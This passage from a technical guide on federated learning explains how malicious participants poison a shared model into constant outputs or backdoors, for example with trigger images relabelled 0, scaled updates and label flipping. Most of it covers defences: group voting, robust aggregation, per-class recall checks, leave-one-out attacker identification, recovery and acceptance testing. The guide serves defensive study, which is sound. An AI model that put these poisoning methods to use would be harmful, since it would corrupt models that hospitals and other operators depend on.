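Another way to limit an agent is to let it influence only one of several models. The coordinating node divides the agents into groups, trains one model per group and has the models vote on each input. If 15 of 20 models choose the correct class and three choose the runner-up, the correct class leads by 12 votes. One malicious agent can reduce that lead by at most two, by turning a correct vote into a vote for the runner-up. So no five malicious agents can change the answer.

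*CARVY-FL* (Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026) tested this under extreme label skew. Each of 100 agents had images of only two of the ten digits, and each group of five combined agents with different digits. With 50 images per agent, the vote was 90.2% accurate without attackers. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above 80% with up to five malicious agents and above 60% with up to nine, compared with two and three for random groups. The guarantee covers every kind of wrong answer, including a constant output, but it does not account for an attacker influencing the grouping. This is possible because the node infers each agent's digits from its first update.

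The attack that Nakada and colleagues tested is also close to a constant-output attack. The malicious agents trained only on images with a small trigger, all labelled 0, and scaled up their updates to replace the group's model. A network trained this way may learn to output 0 for every image. The published success rate covers only images with the trigger, so it does not distinguish a backdoor from a constant output. With a single shared model, one to three malicious agents were enough to raise that rate to nearly 100%.

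Voting suits large federations best. A consortium of five hospitals would have to train each model on one or two hospitals' data, and so would lose much of the benefit of training together.

### Robust rules with secure aggregation

With secure aggregation, the coordinating node receives only the sum of the updates, so it cannot compute their median or the distances between them. One solution is to run the aggregation rule on hidden values, as *PRoVeFL* (2026) does for Krum, the trimmed mean and FLTrust, which weights updates by their agreement with one from trusted data. Computation is a particular concern with Krum, which compares every pair of updates, so the work grows with the square of the number of agents.

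The node can compute the geometric median from sums alone. It starts with an estimate, gives less weight to updates that are further from it, takes the weighted average as the next estimate and repeats. Each agent can calculate its own weight, so secure aggregation can add up the results. But a malicious agent could report a false weight, so the system also has to verify the weights.

Voting is easier to combine with secure aggregation, since the node needs only each group's total. This works with random groups, but Nakada and colleagues' mixed groups require the node to see one update from every agent at the start.

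### Which rule to use

Having few agents limits the choice of combining rule. Krum's guarantee requires at least 2f + 3 agents, where f is the number of attackers, so one attacker requires five agents. *Bulyan*, which applies a trimmed mean to updates that Krum has selected, requires 4f + 3, or seven for one attacker. With four agents, the median and a trimmed mean with f = 1 are the same, as *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) notes.

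If only some agents take part in each round, these limits apply to that round's participants, as *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) emphasises. Suppose 20 of 100 agents are malicious and the node draws ten agents at random each round. Krum's guarantee covers up to three attackers among ten agents, but about one round in nine has more.

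| Conditions | Suitable rule | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Similar data, at least five agents | Coordinatewise median or trimmed mean | Small shifts in many parameters that add up |
| Similar data, attackers who alter the whole network | Multi-Krum, with separate comparisons for each layer and the output biases | Updates that blend in with honest ones |
| Moderate label skew, several agents per class | Trimmed mean with the smallest plausible f | Attackers who outnumber the honest holders of a class |
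| Strong label skew, many agents | Voting between mixed groups | Manipulated grouping; less data per model |
| A class that only one or two agents hold | Plain average with a limit on each parameter's change, plus accuracy tests for each class | Slow attacks |
| Verified training programs, so that only false labels are possible | Plain average with equal weights | Attackers who supply most of the examples for a class |
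| Secure aggregation, many agents | Voting between random groups | Groups that lack some classes |

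## Confirming the damage and restoring the model

### Checks on the predictions

A completed constant-output attack is obvious in the model's predictions, even though it may be hard to find among a million parameters. If the coordinating node draws 20 images at random from a balanced ten-class test set, the probability that a working model gives the same answer for all 20 is about 10 × (1/10)^20, or 1 in 10^19. If the classes are unbalanced, the node should draw equal numbers from each. For example, when 95% of heartbeats are normal, 20 random recordings are all normal 36% of the time, and a working model would then give the same answer for all of them.

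Four checks cover most cases:

- **Distribution of predicted classes.** The node counts the predictions for each class, which needs no labels.
- **Recall per class.** This is the share of a class's examples that the model recognises. A constant-output model has 100% recall for the target class and 0% for every other class.
- **Balanced accuracy.** This is the average of the recalls. With C classes, a constant-output model always scores 1/C, however unequal the classes are.
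- **Trend of the target class's share.** The node runs the same inputs after every round and looks for a class whose share keeps rising.

An output bias can grow for many rounds before any prediction changes, so the node should record the average score of each class too.

A ruined model can have higher plain accuracy than a useful one. Suppose 9,900 of 10,000 network connections are benign and 100 are attacks. The table compares a detector that always predicts "benign" with one that catches 90 of the attacks but raises 200 false alarms.

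| Detector | Accuracy | Recall on attacks | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "benign" | 99.0% | 0% | 50% |
| Catches 90 attacks, 200 false alarms | 97.9% | 90% | 94% |

Accuracy can also suggest a constant output where there is none. *Federated Defense in the Medical Edge* (AL-Mashakbah, Alqammaz and colleagues, 2026) trained an intrusion detector for hospital devices while malicious agents relabelled attack traffic as benign. Of the 300,000 test examples, 240,000 were benign, so a detector that always predicted "benign" would have been 80% accurate. With 30% malicious agents, plain averaging produced a model that was only slightly more accurate, at 82.1%. But its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the four classes, was 75.0%, compared with 22% for an always-benign model. If every error had been an attack classified as benign, the macro-F1 could not have exceeded 44%,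 so the model must also have raised many false alarms on benign traffic.

### Damage that an average hides

The average loss has a similar weakness. It is a weighted sum of the losses for each class, L = Σ w_c L_c, where w_c is the share of class c in the data. The model can misclassify every example of a class with a small share without changing the sum much.

*Defending Against Diverse Attacks in Federated Learning Through Consensus-Based Bi-Level Optimization* (García Trillos, Akash and colleagues, 2024) shows this with 47 classes of handwritten characters. In its peer network, 30% of the agents relabelled the capital letter O as the digit 0. Each malicious agent had 1,200 images and each honest one had 500, so the malicious agents' models did well on the other classes. Each honest agent gave more weight to models with a low average loss on that agent's own data. In a second version, each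 honest agent found the class on which a received model did worst compared with the agent's own model, and reduced the received model's weight accordingly.

| Setting | Overall accuracy | Recall on the letter O |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 84.43% | 63.80% |
| Attack, weights from the average loss | 84.26% | 40.23% |
| Attack, weights from the worst class | 82.79% | 55.73% |

The attack reduced recall for the letter O by more than a third but barely changed overall accuracy. The worst-class criterion recovered much of that loss but sacrificed the malicious agents' useful data on other letters and digits. The criterion is also noisy here because each honest agent had only 100 validation images for 47 classes, or about two per class.

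A model with a constant output misclassifies every example outside the target class, so the average loss can miss the damage only if the target class is very common. The worst-class criterion detects the damage even then, provided the agent has examples of at least one other class.

### A coordinating node with trusted data

Measuring recall per class requires labelled examples of every class, but a small set can be enough. In *VARS-FL* (2026), the node scored agents on held-out network traffic to decide which ones should take part. Reducing the held-out set from 110,407 examples to 2,250 (150 for each of 15 classes) changed the final accuracy by only 0.24 percentage points. That experiment was about choosing useful agents rather than finding malicious ones, but with 150 examples, a recall of 90% has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so a drop to zero would be unmistakable.

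The node can also test each agent's model before averaging. In *BRFID* (2026), one of three agents flipped labels in an intrusion-detection dataset. The validation accuracy of its model fell as it flipped more labels, while the honest agents' models stayed stable.

*Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) turns this comparison into an aggregation rule. The node computes each model's loss on its trusted data, sorts the losses into a low and a high cluster, and averages only the models in the low cluster. Because the node evaluates models on trusted data instead of comparing them with the majority, the method needs only one honest agent. But the clustering splits the agents into two groups even when all are honest, and the method assumes the agents have similar data.

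Under label skew, an honest update can lower accuracy on the trusted set even though it improves the average. In *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening*, Shrestha and Joshi (2026) therefore compare each update's effect on accuracy with the median effect in that round. They reject an update only if its effect is far below the median or its direction or length is unusual. In their experiment, the node had 1,000 trusted digit images, and 10 of the 50 agents relabelled every digit as the next one.

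| | Moderate label skew | Severe label skew |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious updates rejected | 95.8% | 88.6% |
| Honest updates kept | 90.3% | 76.9% |
| Accuracy with rejection | 98.4% | 95.3% |
| Accuracy with trust weights but no rejection | 98.4% | 96.4% |
| Accuracy with plain averaging | 72.8% | 79.6% |

Under severe skew, the method discarded almost a quarter of the honest updates, and the model was slightly less accurate than when the node only reduced the weight of suspicious agents. Even without an attack, the method rejected about 10% of honest updates at moderate skew. It is therefore safer to lower an agent's weight after a single bad score and to exclude the agent only when there is more evidence.

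If the node has no trusted data, a generator network can produce test examples. However, according to *FedFG* (2026), such methods often need additional data or an undamaged global model to guide the generator, so an attack in the first rounds can defeat them.

### Letting the agents vote

Together, the agents have more varied data than the node is likely to collect. In *BaFFLe* (2020), the node sends each new global model to ten randomly chosen agents, along with the most recently accepted models. Each agent measures how the error rate for each class has changed and votes to reject the new model if the change is unusual. If at least q agents reject it, the node discards it and continues from the previous model. This works with secure aggregation because the agents test only the global model.

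In the *BaFFLe* test closest to a constant-output attack, a single attacker made a handwriting model label one whole class as another. The agents' vote detected every attack, with no false alarms, when they compared the new model with 20 earlier ones, but it detected none when they used only ten. A slow attack would be harder to detect than these sudden ones because the error rates change little in any one round and the slightly damaged models become part of the history used for comparison, so the agents should also compare the new model with a much older one.

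Skewed data reduce the number of useful votes. Suppose two of the ten voters are malicious. The quorum q must be at least 3, or these two could block every good model. If four of the eight honest voters have only examples of the target class, a ruined model looks perfect to them. The other four can still reject it if the quorum is 3 or 4. If six have only target-class examples, just two honest voters can detect the damage, and no quorum works. The quorum must be even higher if some honest voters wrongly reject good models. The node can reduce the effect of skewed data by taking a separate vote on each class and counting only agents that have enough examples of that class.

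In newer systems, agents vote on individual updates, which can also identify the attacker. In *FIDELIS* (2025), every agent runs a trained judge model on summaries of each update's gradients, and an update needs more than half of the votes to be accepted. Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury (2026) point out in *PoCQ* that nobody can check votes based on private test data, so a malicious agent can vote against a competitor's good updates. In their system, voters publish the length of the update in each layer and its direction relative to other updates, so that anyone can recompute the result. On skewed medical images, the system identified malicious agents with 106% higher precision than the best older framework they tested.

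*PoCQ* compares parameters, so it does not directly show whether the model always predicts the same class. If a public test set exists, agents can vote on the model's predictions, and others can still check the results.

### Telling an attack from an accident

Honest agents can also produce a useless model. In *OmniMed-FL* (2026), F1 varied by ±0.159 between runs of plain averaging with identical settings under severe label skew, although that range comes from only two random seeds. *Benchmarking Federated Learning and Knowledge Distillation for Point Cloud Classification* (2026) reports that label skew among five agents severely reduced accuracy on two sets of 3D shapes. Four methods that run an optimiser at the coordinating node failed on both datasets. *Impact of Biased Data Injection on Model Integrity in Federated Learning* (Lengl, Benesch and colleagues, 2025) found that biased data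 from one agent can significantly damage a shared medical model, though the effect varies greatly between datasets. An honest hospital with a faulty labelling process could cause the same damage.

Each cause suggests a different experiment, which the node can start from a saved model.

| Possible cause | Typical sign | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Class imbalance | The model predicts the most common class | Give rare classes more weight in the loss |
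| Label skew | The preferred class changes with the agents taking part | Include all agents and shorten local training |
| Step size too large | The loss jumps or parameters become invalid for many agents at once | Lower the step size |
| Attack | The same class keeps gaining, even when other agents change | Leave out one agent at a time |

The step-size experiment is especially useful because a smaller step size should stop an accidental divergence but, as explained earlier, strengthens a constant-output attack.

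To look for a responsible agent, the node can recombine the last round's parameters without each agent in turn. With equal weights, the model without agent j is

W₋ⱼ = (N W − Wⱼ) / (N − 1).

After a sudden attack, leaving out the attacker should restore normal predictions. After a slow one, it may not, because the honest agents began the round with a damaged model. In the earlier one-parameter estimate with 20 agents and r = 0.9, the model settles at 0.345 of the way to the false model. Leaving out the attacker lowers this to 0.310, and leaving out an honest agent raises it to 0.347. If a model predicts only the target class whenever it is more than 0.2 of the way to the false model, all 20 recombined models still do so. The node should therefore compare the target class's scores, which fall only when it leaves out the attacker.

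Further training identifies the attacker more clearly. Ten rounds without the attacker reduce the displacement to 0.12, while ten rounds without an honest agent leave it at about 0.35. Testing all 20 agents this way takes 200 rounds. If there is only one attacker, the node can instead leave out half of the remaining suspects at a time and find the attacker in at most five runs. *SMTFL* (2025) makes a similar comparison during ordinary training by scoring small, changing groups of agents on their joint effect on the global model.

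With secure aggregation, the node can test overlapping groups of agents, as *FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) proposes. Suppose agents 1, 2 and 4 form one group and agents 2, 3 and 5 another. If both groups' combined models fail the test, agent 2 is the simplest explanation. If only the first fails, agents 1 and 4 are the suspects. In tests with 15 agents, the method greatly reduced the success of a label-flipping attack. But it gives up some privacy, and if every group contains an attacker, it flags all the agents.

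An agent whose removal restores the model may be honest, for example a hospital that treats only one disease, so someone has to inspect its labels before calling it an attacker. If removing each agent in turn never restores the model, the cause may be an accident or several attackers working together.

### Repairing the model

Once the checks confirm the damage, the operator can repair the model in five steps:

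1. **Stop.** Suspend training, take the damaged model out of use, and keep the saved models and messages for the investigation.
2. **Return to a saved model.** Choose one from before the target class's share or average score began to rise.
3. **Exclude.** Leave out the agents responsible, and correct any faulty data or settings.
4. **Retrain.** Continue with the remaining agents, and keep the detector and the robust aggregation rule switched on.
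5. **Test again.** Use examples that played no part in choosing the saved model or the excluded agents.

The last model with normal predictions may already have moved toward the false model. If the output becomes constant at 0.2 of the way there, a model saved at 0.19 may still predict normally. Honest training would reduce a displacement of 0.2 to below 0.01 in 29 rounds if each round leaves a fraction r = 0.9 of it, but would need about 300 rounds with r = 0.99. Late in training, recovery can therefore take fewer rounds from an older saved model, even though the agents have to repeat some work.

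Retraining from scratch removes the attacker's influence completely but takes the most rounds. *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents FAUN, a method meant to be faster. FAUN averages the malicious agents' last ten updates and adjusts the average on a small clean dataset to make it as harmful as possible. It subtracts the adjusted update from the global model in each of the first ten recovery rounds, and ordinary training by the honest agents follows. The table shows the results for digits after 6 of 20 agents had reduced the model's accuracy to 70.4%. The other three methods reuse stored updates to speed up or replace retraining.

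| Method | Rounds | Time | Accuracy after recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | 200 | 406 s | 97.8% |
| FedRecover | 200 | 790 s | 92.7% |
| FedEraser | 200 | 490 s | 95.3% |
| Crab | 200 | 376 s | 93.6% |
| FAUN | 50 | 124 s | 96.3% |

Two of the methods meant to be faster than retraining took longer and produced worse models. FAUN took less than a third as long as retraining, but its model had an error rate of 3.7%, compared with 2.2% after retraining. For a small model, retraining is probably worth the extra minutes.

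Honest training alone may be enough to restore a model after a constant-output attack. Zhao and colleagues attribute most of FAUN's accuracy recovery to the honest training that follows the subtraction, although they did not compare FAUN with honest training alone. In *FedUP* (2025), which removes an attacker's influence by setting some parameters to zero, a few extra rounds with honest agents restored the lost performance. According to the paper, however, the number of rounds needed is as hard to predict as the length of ordinary training.

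A constant output should be easier to repair than a backdoor, since honest training corrects it. Once the attacker is gone, a lead of 21 would disappear in about nine rounds at the earlier rate of up to 2.4 per round for balanced digits. It would take about 88 rounds at 0.24 per round, the rate when 95% of the examples belong to the target class. Repair could take even longer if the false model was nearly blank, since the earlier layers would then receive almost no training signal at first.

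The original experiments do not test these estimates. In Shalom and colleagues' constant-output experiment on digits, the node caught the attacker before it could affect the model, so the result is evidence about preventing damage, not repairing it.

Any remaining attackers can also interfere with the recovery. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Federated Unlearning* (2025) introduces BadUnlearn, an attack in which malicious agents send updates designed to keep the model damaged while the node tries to repair it. The attack succeeded against existing recovery methods. An operator who finds one attacker should therefore keep testing the other agents throughout the repair.

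### An acceptance test for a protected system

Before relying on a system whose supplier describes it as protected, an operator can test it on a copy of the federation, with the real number of agents, realistic label skew and the step sizes planned for the whole of training:

1. **Attack a copy without the defence.** If the attack does not produce a constant output there, make it stronger, because surviving a weak attack proves little.
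2. **Run the defence without an attack.** Compare the recall for each class with plain averaging, and count how often the system excludes honest agents, especially any that alone hold a rare class.
3. **Run the defence against several versions of the attack.** Include an early start, a late start, alternating honest and false messages, repeated parameters, a change to the output biases only, and false labels. Use both the most common and the rarest class as targets, and as many colluding agents as the supplier says the system can withstand.
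4. **Practise a recovery.** Load a ruined model, follow the five repair steps, and record how many rounds it takes to restore every class.

The operator should set the pass mark in advance, for example that no class's recall ends more than five percentage points below its value without an attack and that no honest agent remains excluded. One successful run is weak evidence. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5% takes at least 59 independent runs without a failure, because a system that failed 5% of the time would still pass 59 in a row about 5% of the time. The result applies only to the attacks and settings tested, so the operator should repeat the test whenever the number of agents, their data or the training schedule changes substantially.
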